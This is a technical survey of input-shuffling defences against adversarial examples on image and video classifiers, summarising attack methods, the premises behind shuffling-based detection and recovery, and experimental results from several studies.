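# Input-shuffling defences against adversarial examples

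## Adversarial examples, detectors and the case for shuffling

Input-shuffling defences are methods of protecting image and video classifiers from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model misclassify them. The defender reorders the frames of a video, or cuts an image into squares and rearranges them, and runs the classifier on the result. *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Hwang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to networks that recognise human actions in video, and *ShuffleDetect* (Chitic, Topal and Leprévost, 2023) applied it to photographs. Both build on the observation that a network often gives an ordinary input the same label after the rearrangement, while the attacker's alteration often stops working.

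### What a classifier outputs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, which its developers fit to labelled examples. A classifier network takes an input x and returns one number for each class. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write this output as F(x) = softmax(Z(x)), where Z(x) is the list of raw scores, or logits. Softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials, which yields probabilities. For example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The label C(x) is the class with the highest probability, and that probability is the confidence. The networks in *ShuffleDetect* sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, into 1,000 categories.

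The probabilities always sum to 1, so every input gets a label, even a scrambled photograph. The label can also be wrong when confidence is high. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a network that classifies handwritten digits. It misclassified 89.4% of their adversarial examples, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

Training reduces a loss J(x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability for input x. Developers compute how the loss changes with each parameter and adjust the parameters to lower it. The same computation gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows how much the loss would rise or fall if any given pixel became slightly brighter. Most of the attacks below use that gradient.

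### Perturbations and their budget

Let x be a clean (unmodified) input and y its correct label. The attacker adds a perturbation δ to obtain x′ = x + δ, and succeeds if C(x′) differs from y while x′ stays close to x. Carlini and Wagner describe the usual measures of closeness. The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ, the L2 distance is the Euclidean distance, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. An L∞ limit gives the attacker a perturbation budget ε, which means every pixel may change by up to ε.

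An 8-bit image stores each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 means four steps on that scale, about 1.6% of the full range. A grey pixel with the value 120 may end between 116 and 124. A nearly black pixel with the value 2 may end between 0 and 6, because attack programs clip values that would fall below 0, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains. The change to one pixel is hard to see, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, and the attacker chooses separately whether to raise or lower each one.

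Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes can have such large effects. Suppose a score is the weighted sum w·x of n input values, with weights of average absolute value m. An attacker who raises each value with a positive weight by ε and lowers each value with a negative weight by ε raises the score by εmn. For a fixed ε, this change grows in proportion to n. With n = 150,528 and ε = 4/255, the score moves by about 2,360m. If the attacker picked the signs at random and all weights had the same size, the score would typically move by εm√n, or about 6m, so almost all of the perturbation's effect comes from matching its signs to those of the weights.

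Real networks are not linear, but changes this small can still make them misclassify images. Goodfellow and colleagues made the image classifier GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph of a panda by changing each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the lowest-order bit of an 8-bit image. Carlini and Wagner made the Inception v3 network misclassify ImageNet photographs by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

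### The attacks

A targeted attack tries to produce one chosen wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Attacks also differ in the attacker's access to the network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) defines white-box access as having the network's architecture, parameters and gradients, and black-box access as being able only to submit inputs and read the outputs.

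Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x, y)). The targeted version uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step.

The iterated form of FGSM, called I-FGSM or the basic iterative method (BIM), takes many small FGSM steps. It recomputes the gradient after each step and clips the total perturbation so that no pixel changes by more than ε. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced a version in which each step changes a pixel by one level out of 255. Hwang and colleagues use 30 steps of ε/30 each, with ε = 4/255, and optimise the perturbations of all frames together.

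Projected gradient descent (PGD) works like BIM but starts from a random point within the budget. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and reached almost the same loss every time. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better.

The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for a small perturbation δ instead of working within a fixed size limit. It minimises the size of δ plus a penalty that falls until the wrong label's score exceeds all others by a margin the attacker sets. Carlini and Wagner built it to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attacks succeeded on every image.

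*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) also looks for the smallest change that fools a network. This untargeted attack treats the network as linear around the current input, takes the shortest step to a boundary between two labels, and repeats only until the label changes.

Evolutionary search needs no gradient, so an attacker can use it with only black-box access to a network, provided the network outputs its probabilities. In the version that Chitic and colleagues use, the attacker keeps a population of 40 copies of the image. Over up to 10,000 generations, the attacker mutates their pixels by 1/255 at a time, up to a total of 8/255, and favours the copies to which the network assigns the highest probability of the target label.

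Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. Chitic and colleagues ran their attacks on 100 photographs and ten networks, and 6,727 of 8,000 untargeted runs succeeded, compared with 3,019 of 7,000 targeted runs. FGSM succeeded in 761 of 1,000 untargeted runs but only 41 of 1,000 targeted runs. The attacks had different perturbation budgets (2/255 for FGSM, 1/255 for BIM and the L∞ version of PGD, and 8/255 for evolutionary search), so differences between their success rates partly reflect those budgets.

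An attacker with white-box access knows every parameter of the classifier but may not know that the defender shuffles the input. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence is called an adaptive attack. A common tool for adaptive attacks is expectation over transformation (EOT), from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). EOT optimises a perturbation for its average effect over many random transformations of the input.

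### Recovery, detection and their error rates

A defender can try to recover the correct label despite the attack, or only to detect that the input was attacked, without determining the correct label. Detection is easier, but someone must then decide what to do with a flagged input. In *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations*, Mekala, Magnusson and colleagues (2019), whose work the US Navy partly funded, imagine a ship's camera system that discards the flagged image and warns the commander.

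A detector's detection rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags. Most detectors compute a score for each input and flag those whose score exceeds a threshold, so lowering the threshold raises both rates. For a shuffling detector, the natural score is the disagreement rate, which is the share of an input's shuffled copies that the classifier labels differently from the original.

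The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial example scores higher than a randomly chosen clean input. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. A detector with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false positive rates that a working system needs.

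A detector's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, also depends on how rare attacks are. If a detector has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, nine out of ten flags are correct in a test with equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs. In a stream of 10,000 inputs that includes 10 adversarial examples, the same detector raises 9 correct flags and 999 false ones. Chitic and colleagues calculate precision using equal numbers of clean and adversarial inputs, so their precision figures do not apply where attacks are rare.

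### What a shuffle is

A shuffle is a permutation of the parts of an input. It changes where the parts stand and leaves their values alone.

For a video of T frames, X = (x(1), …, x(T)), let σ be a permutation of the numbers 1 to T, which lists each number exactly once in some order. The shuffled video is (x(σ(1)), …, x(σ(T))). Hwang and colleagues control how much shuffling disturbs the video by dividing it into chunks of N consecutive frames and permuting only within each chunk. With N = 4, frames 1, 2, 3, 4 might become 3, 1, 4, 2. A video of 32 frames has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, but only 24⁸, about 1.1 × 10¹¹, when frames must stay within chunks of four. The defence they finally propose copies short runs of frames from nearby positions, so, unlike in a permutation, a frame may appear twice or drop out.

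A grid divides an image I of n by n pixels into (n/s)² square patches, each s pixels wide, where s divides n. Applying a permutation σ to the patches gives the shuffled image, which Chitic and colleagues write as sh_σ(I, s). Each patch moves as a block and keeps its orientation. The networks in their study take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so s = 56 gives 16 patches and 16! ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³ possible orders, including the original order, which the detector excludes. With s = 112 there are 4 patches and 24 orders. With s = 1, each patch is a single pixel.

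A patch shuffle preserves most of an image's fine structure but destroys its layout, so an animal's head may end up below its feet. A 224-pixel image has 99,904 pairs of pixels that touch side by side or one above the other. With s = 56, the shuffle can separate only the 1,344 pairs that lie on either side of a grid line, about 1.3% of the total. Even with s = 16, which gives 196 patches, it can separate fewer than 6%.

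Shuffling acts on the clean input and the perturbation separately. If P denotes the shuffle, then P(x + δ) = Px + Pδ. The shuffled perturbation Pδ contains the same numbers as δ, so its L0, L2 and L∞ sizes are the same, whereas blurring can shrink a perturbation. Shuffling also doesn't separate the perturbation from the content beneath it, because the altered pixels of a patch move with the patch. It changes only the position of each piece, and therefore how the pieces relate to each other. Anyone who knows the permutation σ can undo the shuffle, and some defenders keep a fixed permutation of the pixels as a secret key.

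### The argument for shuffling, and its two premises

The case for shuffling rests on two premises. Premise 1 is that shuffling a clean input does not change its label: C(Px) = C(x). Premise 2 is that shuffling removes the effect of an adversarial perturbation. If both hold, a label that changes under shuffling indicates an attack, and the labels of the shuffled copies can be used to recover the correct label. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, likewise say that any image transformation used for detection should leave the prediction on a clean image unchanged and significantly change the prediction on an adversarial example.

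Premise 2 has a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form, which is enough for detection, is that shuffling changes the attacker's label, C(Px′) ≠ C(x′), even if the new label is also wrong. The stronger form, which recovery needs, is that shuffling restores the correct label, C(Px′) = y. Chitic and colleagues rely on the weaker form, and Hwang and colleagues rely on the stronger.

Both premises have to hold for the same shuffle. Shuffling does not help if clean images survive a coarse shuffle but only a fine one defeats the perturbation. Chitic and colleagues chose their patch size from their earlier experiment, which shows this tension. The experiment used 84 photographs, ten networks and 437 adversarial examples from each of two targeted attacks, with one permutation per patch size. The table gives the percentage of images for which each outcome occurred after the shuffle.

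| Patch size s (number of patches) | Clean image keeps its label | Evolutionary search: target label survives | Evolutionary search: correct label returns | BIM: target label survives | BIM: correct label returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 (4) | 88.4 | 4.5 | 62.3 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| 56 (16) | 67.6 | 0.4 | 39.3 | 14.1 | 15.8 |
| 32 (49) | 18.0 | 0.0 | 9.2 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| 16 (196) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

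At s = 16, the weaker form of premise 2 holds in every case, since no adversarial example keeps its target label. But 99.6% of the clean images also change label, so the detector would flag nearly everything and be useless. At s = 112, most clean images keep their label, but 41.8% of the BIM examples also keep theirs and would pass as clean.

Chitic and colleagues chose s = 56 as the best balance, but that choice is less clear when the detector uses a single permutation. Against evolutionary search, the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate is 67 percentage points at s = 56 (sixteen patches) and 84 points at s = 112 (four patches). Against BIM, sixteen patches do better, with a gap of 54 points compared with 47 for four patches. Sixteen patches also have a practical advantage because they give a detector a virtually unlimited supply of different permutations, whereas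 four patches allow only 23 besides the original order.

The columns for the returning label show that shuffling can detect many more adversarial examples than it corrects. At s = 56, one shuffle removes the target label from 85.9% of the BIM examples but restores the correct label in only 15.8%. Most of them get some third label. Recovery worked much better on video. On I3D, one of the action-recognition networks that Hwang and colleagues tested, an I-FGSM attack left 0.3% of the videos with a correct label, and a single shuffle raised the figure to 92.2%. They had tuned the shuffle for that network against that same attack, which favoured the result, but the result explains why recovery is a reasonable aim for video and a much more doubtful one for photographs.

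No theorem supports either premise. In the linear model above, the score of a shuffled adversarial example is w·Px + w·Pδ. Shuffling breaks the second term's alignment with the weights, as premise 2 requires, but it scrambles the first term just as thoroughly, so premise 1 fails. The asymmetry must therefore come from the way trained networks use their inputs, and only experiments can establish how large it is. Chitic and colleagues compare their procedure with probabilistic tests for prime numbers, in which each round that a number passes makes it more likely to be prime. They acknowledge that, although mathematicians have bounds on how often a composite number passes such a test, nobody has a bound on how often an adversarial example passes a given number of shuffles. They call their choice of parameters purely experimental.

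### Other checks of prediction consistency

Shuffling belongs to a family of defences that transform an input and compare predictions. Liu and colleagues divide these transformations into those that change pixel values and those that change pixel coordinates.

Noise, smoothing and compression modify the input's values. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) is the best-known detector of this sort, and it differs from detectors that only set a threshold on the model's confidence. Randomized smoothing is a defence that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input and combines the resulting labels. Like shuffling, it has to meet both premises at one setting. When Hwang and colleagues tried it on I3D with very weak noise (a standard deviation of 0.008), the network labelled 99.8% of the clean videos correctly but only 0.3% of the attacked ones. These figures were 77.9% and 44.4% with noise of 0.06, and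 both fell at 0.12, to 43.1% and 36.9%.

Affine transformations, such as rotation, shear, scaling and translation, move pixels but keep straight lines straight and neighbouring pixels together. Mekala and colleagues rotate an image in steps of half a degree and measure how far the network's confidence in the original label falls. In one of their examples, a half-degree rotation cut the probability of "submarine" on an adversarial example from about 73% to about 13%, and the label changed to "carrier ship". They report a detection accuracy of up to 96.85% on held-out images. They tested only FGSM attacks, and they had trained the network on randomly transformed images, which helps its predictions on clean images survive the transformations. Hwang and colleagues and Chitic and colleagues instead use ready-made networks without training them on shuffled inputs.

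Liu and colleagues tested transformations of both kinds against Carlini-Wagner, FGSM and BIM attacks on Inception v3. No single transformation detected every attack, so they combined nine. Their coordinate changes (translation, flips, rotation, shear and scaling) did not include shuffling, so the finding is a reason for caution about shuffling but does not measure how well it works.

Several video defences resemble frame shuffling but rely on the frames being in their natural order. In *AdvIT*, Xiao, Deng and colleagues (2019) estimate the motion between frames and use it to build an artificial version of the current frame from earlier ones. They flag the real frame as adversarial if the model's outputs on the two versions disagree strongly. They report detecting more than 95% of adversarial frames, and almost as many against an adaptive attack that used EOT. *Identifying and Resisting Adversarial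 Videos Using Temporal Consistency* (2019) also compares adjacent frames, then applies denoisers to reduce the perturbation.

*PAT* (Thakur and Li) averages the frames just before and just after the current one and subtracts the current frame. Where motion is smooth, most of the static background cancels and the perturbation stands out. A separate network, trained on clean differences and on differences with added Gaussian noise, decides whether the frame is adversarial, so PAT does not compare labels. It reached an AUC of 94.2% on a mixture of attacks that altered either a few frames or all of them. The subtraction works only because adjacent frames are similar, and shuffling the frames would remove that similarity.

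## How well clean inputs survive reordering

Premise 1 requires clean inputs to keep their labels after shuffling. How often they do depends above all on whether the task can be solved without knowing the order of the pieces, but also on the network and the size of the pieces. When a clean input's label changes, a detector raises a false alarm, and a recovery method may replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

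### Videos of everyday actions

Hwang and colleagues tested the premise on Kinetics-400, a set of video clips showing 400 kinds of human action. They drew ten test videos per class at random and kept the 1,900 that all four of their networks labelled correctly. Each network therefore starts at 100% accuracy, and its accuracy after a change is the share of videos that keep their label. The networks (I3D, SlowFast, ir-CSN and X3D) are all 3D convolutional, meaning they slide small filters over height, width and time, so a filter can respond to movement across neighbouring frames. X3D takes 16 frames as input and the others take 32.

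Hwang and colleagues first removed all motion from each video by replacing its frames with copies of a single frame, and repeated this for every frame in turn. Accuracy was still 69.4% for SlowFast, 69.1% for I3D, 67.4% for X3D and 62.3% for ir-CSN. A single frame is therefore enough for these models to classify well over half of the videos correctly.

They then shuffled the frames within chunks of 4, 8, 16 or 32. In a chunk of four, no frame moves more than three places, so the action unfolds in roughly the right order. A chunk of 32 covers the whole video, so the frames can end up in any order. Accuracy fell as the chunks grew, but even with the whole video shuffled it stayed above the single-frame figure for every network. Shuffling rows of pixels in groups of the same size lowered accuracy much more.

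Three of the videos show where the robustness comes from. One, labelled "riding or walking with a horse", shows a horse, a rider and a farm, and kept its label in all 100 random orders the researchers tried. A tattooing video, in which the tattoo machine is informative but the background is not, was moderately robust. A video of someone eating chips in front of a wooden wall often lost its label, which neither the wall nor the hand suggests.

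Hwang and colleagues confirmed this pattern with three artificial datasets of eight-frame videos, in which an object moves across a background in one of eight directions. In the first dataset, background, object and direction all indicate the class. In the second, the background is random, and in the third, only the direction indicates the class. They trained a small 3D network on each dataset. The networks withstood shuffling well when the background or object was informative. When only the direction was informative, accuracy on fully shuffled videos was 28.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

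Hwang and colleagues propose that that figure is above chance because random orders still contain stretches of steady motion. For example, if the order is 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, a filter that spans three frames, with padding at the ends, covers the groups (2, 3), (2, 3, 4), (3, 4, 1), (4, 1, 5) and (1, 5). Three of the five run steadily forward. On the Kinetics videos, accuracy did rise with the share of such groups.

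This can't be the whole explanation for the artificial videos, though. A uniformly random order contains backward runs as often as forward ones, so the runs do not distinguish leftward from rightward motion. But the object's positions lie along a line in any order, so a network can still identify the axis of movement. If the eight directions form four opposite pairs and the starting point doesn't indicate the direction, a network that always identified the axis and then guessed between its two directions would score 50%. A score of 28.7% is thus possible without any information about order. For most Kinetics labels the direction doesn't matter, since a horse ridden to the left has the same label as one ridden to the right.

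### Photographs

Photographs survive less well. In the patch-size experiment described earlier, the share of clean images that kept their label fell from 88.4% with four patches to 0.4% with 196. Each figure came from a single permutation, which might have changed unusually few or unusually many labels, but a larger test by Chitic and colleagues suggests that the one used at 56 pixels was typical. Over 100 photographs and 100 permutations, a shuffle changed the label 34.7% of the time, close to the 32.4% in the first experiment. The rate ranged from 26.4% for the network DenseNet169 to 44.4% for MobileNet.

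Individual images differ widely from this average. On average across the ten networks, 36.6 of the 100 photographs changed label under five permutations or fewer, while 10.9 changed label under more than 95. Seven photographs changed label under more than 90 permutations on every network. Premise 1 is close to true for some images and false for others, so voting over more permutations cannot remove all the false alarms.

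Convolutional networks probably still recognise so many shuffled photographs because they rely heavily on local texture, such as fur or bark, and less on overall shape. A patch shuffle preserves texture inside each patch but breaks up shape. Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested both kinds of damage on a ResNet-18 network and Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 257 categories. When they repainted the photographs in the style of random paintings, which changes the texture but keeps the outlines, the network recognised only 16.8% of the images it had previously labelled correctly. When they cut the photographs into four patches and shuffled them, it recognised 84.8%.

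Object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it, behave similarly. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) swapped random patches inside the boxes three times and found only a modest change in the detector's confidence. In one example, the detector mistook a shark for an aeroplane both before and after the swaps.

Fine surface texture does not fully explain the results. Shuffling 32-pixel patches keeps more than 97% of touching pixel pairs together, yet only 18% of the labels survive. Either the networks also use features tens of pixels across, such as an eye or a wheel, or the artificial edges along the grid lines disturb them. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) points out a weakness in the standard test for texture reliance. The test uses images whose shape suggests one class and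 whose texture suggests another, so a network's shape score can rise because it uses shape better or merely because it uses texture worse.

### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training is a common defence in which developers attack a network during training and teach it to classify the resulting adversarial examples correctly. Zhang and Zhu found that it makes networks more reliant on shape and more sensitive to shuffling. The table shows their Caltech-256 results in percent. The attack column gives accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, and the last three columns give the share of correctly classified images that keep their label after a shuffle.

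| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | 4 patches | 16 patches | 64 patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3 | 0 | 84.8 | 51.5 | 10.8 |
| Underfitted control | 69.0 | 0 | 75.6 | 33.4 | 6.0 |
| Trained against PGD, ε = 1/255 | 79.1 | 1.7 | 78.1 | 35.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained against PGD, ε = 4/255 | 72.2 | 20.1 | 68.5 | 26.5 | 8.2 |
| Trained against PGD, ε = 8/255 | 66.4 | 31.2 | 58.1 | 20.1 | 7.7 |

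Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, and a less accurate network might lose more labels for that reason alone. Zhang and Zhu therefore trained a control network on clean images but left it underfitted so that its accuracy would be similarly low. With four patches, the control keeps 75.6% of its labels, compared with 58.1% for the network with the strongest adversarial training, so lower accuracy explains only part of the loss. The network trained at 4/255 is more accurate than the control on clean images but still keeps fewer labels.

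Combining shuffling with a robust network causes more false alarms. With 16 patches, a single shuffle changes the label of 48.5% of clean images on the standard network and 79.9% on the most robust one. With 64 patches, shuffling changes nearly all the labels on every network, so the difference between networks no longer matters.

### The selection of easy inputs

Both of the main shuffling studies tested only inputs that every one of their networks classified correctly. Hwang and colleagues, who used four networks, discarded more than half of the 4,000 videos they had drawn. Chitic and colleagues chose photographs from ten ImageNet classes that all ten of their networks had labelled correctly. This selection makes the comparison between networks fairer, and it means that accuracy after shuffling equals the share of labels that stay the same. But inputs that four or ten networks all classify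 correctly are probably easier than average, with several cues pointing to the same label. A working system also receives borderline inputs, for which two labels have nearly equal probability and a small disturbance can change the result. It also receives clean inputs that the network misclassifies, and shuffling can change those labels too and raise a false alarm.

The published survival rates are therefore probably too high for ordinary inputs, though neither study measured by how much. Zhang and Zhu applied a milder filter, keeping every image that the network under test classified correctly, even if other networks misclassified it. With the same patch size of 56 pixels, their standard network gave the same label after shuffling to 51.5% of images from Caltech-256 and 24.9% from Tiny ImageNet, compared with the 67.6% that Chitic and colleagues report. The datasets and networks also differed,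 and Tiny ImageNet images are only 64 pixels wide before enlargement, so each patch holds only 16 by 16 original pixels.

A related limitation, which Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, is that they used only Kinetics-400. They suggest further tests on Sports-1M, which contains only sports videos, and on AVA.

### Vision transformers

The networks in both studies are convolutional. Many newer systems use vision transformers, which cut an image into patches themselves, typically 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token. The tokens then exchange information through self-attention, an operation that does not depend on their order. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (Mannes, Maturi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a transformer has information about a patch's location only because its designers add a position encoding. An absolute encoding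 adds a vector for each location once, at the input. A rotary encoding rotates some of the numbers inside every attention layer by angles that depend on the patch's row and column.

*Understanding and Improving Robustness of Vision Transformers through Patch-based Negative Augmentation* (2021) notes that shuffling an image's patches is equivalent to shuffling the position encodings if the patches line up with the transformer's own grid. Premise 1 then depends entirely on how much the model uses position. One extreme is a transformer with no position encoding, which *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reports is only about 1.5 percentage points less accurate than one with it. Its output is exactly the same for every order of the patches, so a shuffle along its grid never changes the label of a clean image or an adversarial example, and would detect nothing.

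In practice, it matters whether the shuffled patches align with the transformer's token grid. The 56-pixel patches of Chitic and colleagues do not fit a 16-pixel grid, because 56 is three and a half times 16. Some patch borders would cut through tokens, and many patches would land half a token out of alignment, changing the tokens' contents as well as their positions. Patches of 112 or 32 pixels would fit. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) found that DeiT transformers keep their accuracy under patch shuffling better than convolutional networks do, and that they do best when the shuffled patches are exactly the model's own.

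More recent measurements show a stronger dependence on position. In transformers with absolute position encodings, Mannes and colleagues found about 20 internal features per model that encode a patch's row or column. Exchanging these features between patches of the same image, without changing the pixels, lowered ImageNet accuracy by 24 to 31 percentage points. Exchanging them between patches at the same position in different images, which preserves the position information, lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Shuffling the image itself would probably lower accuracy more than the first exchange did, since these features encode only part of the position information.

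The type of encoding makes a large difference. *LieRE* (2024) introduces a more flexible rotary encoding and compares several types on shuffled patches. On the small photographs of CIFAR-100, accuracy fell from 63.9% to 19.6% with an absolute encoding and from 70.0% to 10.8% with one version of LieRE. On UCF101, a set of action videos, accuracy fell only from 40.9% to 39.5% with an absolute encoding, but from 44.7% to 28.0% with LieRE. In these tests, the models with LieRE encodings were the most accurate on ordered images and the most sensitive to shuffling.

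Training also has an effect. *Visual Anagrams* tests whether models can classify both images in a pair that differ only in how their parts are arranged. DINOv2, EVA-CLIP and SigLIP2, which were trained on unlabelled or captioned images, do best, while equally accurate models trained on class labels do worse. Rearranging the parts changes the correct label, so a classifier that gets both images right must violate premise 1. Together, the transformer results suggest that the premise weakens as image encoders improve, but none of these studies measured how often a ShuffleDetect-style shuffle changes the label of a clean photograph on the newest encoders.

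### Tasks that depend on order

Some video labels depend on frame order. A shuffled clip of a car speeding up contains the same frames as a shuffled clip of it slowing down. *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a pair of labels order-necessary if the unordered set of frames has the same distribution under both. It proves that, given only randomly ordered frames, no method can distinguish two such labels better than always choosing the more common one.

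Suppose the two labels are equally common and a classifier is correct on a share a of the ordered clips. After a full shuffle, it can be correct on at most half of them. Its answers before and after the shuffle can agree only where both are correct (at most 0.5 of the clips) or where the first was wrong (1 − a). The label must therefore change, raising a false alarm, on at least a − 0.5 of the clips. For a classifier that is 95% accurate, that is at least 45% of clean inputs after one shuffle, and this minimum rises with accuracy. The bound does not apply to shuffling within short chunks, because that preserves the coarse order.

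Neither of the two main shuffling studies used Something-Something, a dataset that would be a natural test for action classifiers because it has labels such as pushing an object from left to right. The closest evidence comes from video-language models, which answer written questions about a video. When Luan and colleagues shuffled the frames for Qwen3.5-9B, its accuracy fell from 32.1% to 23.3% on TOMATO and from 56.1% to 37.6% on TVBench, two benchmarks about motion and temporal order. On TimeBlind, which pairs videos that differ only in timing, shuffling reduced the score of every model they tested to between 4% and 11%, around the 6.25% expected from guessing.

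On many other tasks, video-language models depend little on frame order. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision kept more than 82% of their accuracy on nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) found small drops or slight gains in emotion recognition after shuffling. Qwen3-VL, for example, rose from 0.5511 to 0.5538 on one dataset. Specialised video networks without a language component performed much worse on the same task when frames were shuffled, so the robustness that Hwang and colleagues found in action networks does not extend to every vision-only model.

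*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) reports a similar result for questions about colliding objects. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 37.1% correctly with ordered frames, 40.0% with shuffled frames and 17.1% with no frames, so the frames helped but their order did not. This test had only 105 questions, but in 38 of the study's 41 comparisons, the confidence interval for the advantage of the true order included zero. The study also warns that an unchanged average can hide individual answers that changed in opposite directions, which applies to most of these results. This matters for Premise 1 because it concerns individual inputs. If shuffling corrects ten answers and spoils ten others, accuracy stays the same, but a detector that flags changed answers raises twenty false alarms.

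Results can also differ between models in the same study. *The Temporal Moderation Gap* (2026) examines safety filters for generated video. The average similarity score from X-CLIP, a video-text model, was almost the same for ordered clips (0.2429) and shuffled clips (0.2430). A second model judged whole clips for harmful content, and its scores depended on both the order and the direction of the frames.

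Many video-language models are insensitive to frame order, which is partly a weakness that developers are trying to remove. Luan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 4,000 synthetic clips whose labels mostly require frame order. Its accuracy on ordered TOMATO videos rose from 32.1% to 54.6%, but it reached only 25.6% on shuffled ones. Shuffling therefore lowered the trained model's accuracy by 29 points, compared with about 9 for the original. Clean videos can still survive shuffling on a current model when a single frame gives away the action label, but accuracy already drops on questions about motion, and it drops more for the models that answer them best.

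## Why reordering breaks many perturbations

Premise 2 holds well for ordinary attacks on some video networks, where shuffling removes nearly all of the perturbation's effect. On shuffled photographs, the network usually stops giving the attacker's label but still doesn't give the correct one (see the patch-size table). Researchers understand the causes better for video because they have tested them there, whereas for images they have mostly had to infer them.

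### Shuffling attacked videos

Hwang and colleagues attacked their 1,900 Kinetics videos by running untargeted I-FGSM for 30 steps with a budget of 4/255. They then shuffled the attacked frames within chunks, as they had with the clean videos.

Before shuffling, the attack cut accuracy to 0.3% on I3D, 2.3% on SlowFast, 8.3% on ir-CSN and 1.8% on X3D. Shuffling raised accuracy above 50% at every chunk size on all of these networks except X3D. On I3D and SlowFast, accuracy came close to that on shuffled clean videos, so little of the attack's effect remained.

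Shuffling frames within chunks of just four was enough to defeat the attack, even though each frame moves only 1.25 places on average and stays in place a quarter of the time. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this works because the attack depends on both the perturbation's pattern over time and the position of each frame's perturbation in the clip.

### Temporal pattern and frame position

The table shows the tests of both causes, with accuracy in percent.

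| Input | I3D | SlowFast | ir-CSN | X3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attack, all frames optimised together | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.3 | 1.8 |
| Each frame's perturbation computed separately | 1.0 | 5.7 | 11.8 | 2.4 |
| Same perturbation in every frame | 17.9 | 27.5 | 26.6 | 8.3 |
| One attacked frame repeated through the clip | 61.1 | 60.4 | 52.9 | 45.9 |
| One clean frame repeated through the clip | 69.1 | 69.4 | 62.3 | 67.4 |

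To test whether the temporal pattern matters, Hwang and colleagues forced the attack to use the same perturbation in every frame. This static attack left between 8.3% and 27.5% of the videos correctly classified, so variation over time helps the attacker. But on a 32-frame clip, a static perturbation also has only 1/32 as many values to adjust, which would weaken it anyway.

The attack that computes each frame's perturbation separately avoids that problem and is nearly as strong as the ordinary attack. Optimising the frames together lowers accuracy by only another 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. Coordination between frames therefore accounts for little of the attack's strength, and Hwang and colleagues agree that the temporal pattern cannot fully explain why shuffling works.

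Researchers tested the effect of position by filling a whole clip with copies of one attacked frame. Each copy of the perturbation was still on the image it was made for, but all except one were in the wrong position in the clip. Accuracy rose to between 45.9% and 61.1%. On three networks, this is within 10 percentage points of the accuracy with a repeated clean frame, while on X3D the gap is 21.5 points.

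Repeating a frame also removes all variation over time, so this test cannot separate the effects of position and pattern. Hwang and colleagues separated them more clearly by attacking a clip made of one repeated clean frame. The attack still produced visibly different perturbations at different positions. Their defence also works on I3D against an attack that alters a single frame and so has no pattern across frames to disrupt.

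*Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) measures how a frame's position affects its perturbation, using BIM attacks on C3D, an older network that takes 16 frames. The researchers moved the start of the clip so that the same frame appeared at each of the 16 positions in turn, then compared the perturbations it received. A correlation of 1 means that two perturbations have the same pattern. The average correlation was between 0.32 and 0.47 for adjacent positions and fell as low as 0.17 for distant ones. Moving the clip also replaces frames at its ends, so position is not the only thing that changes. Still, all the correlations are well above zero, which suggests that part of the perturbation is common to every position.

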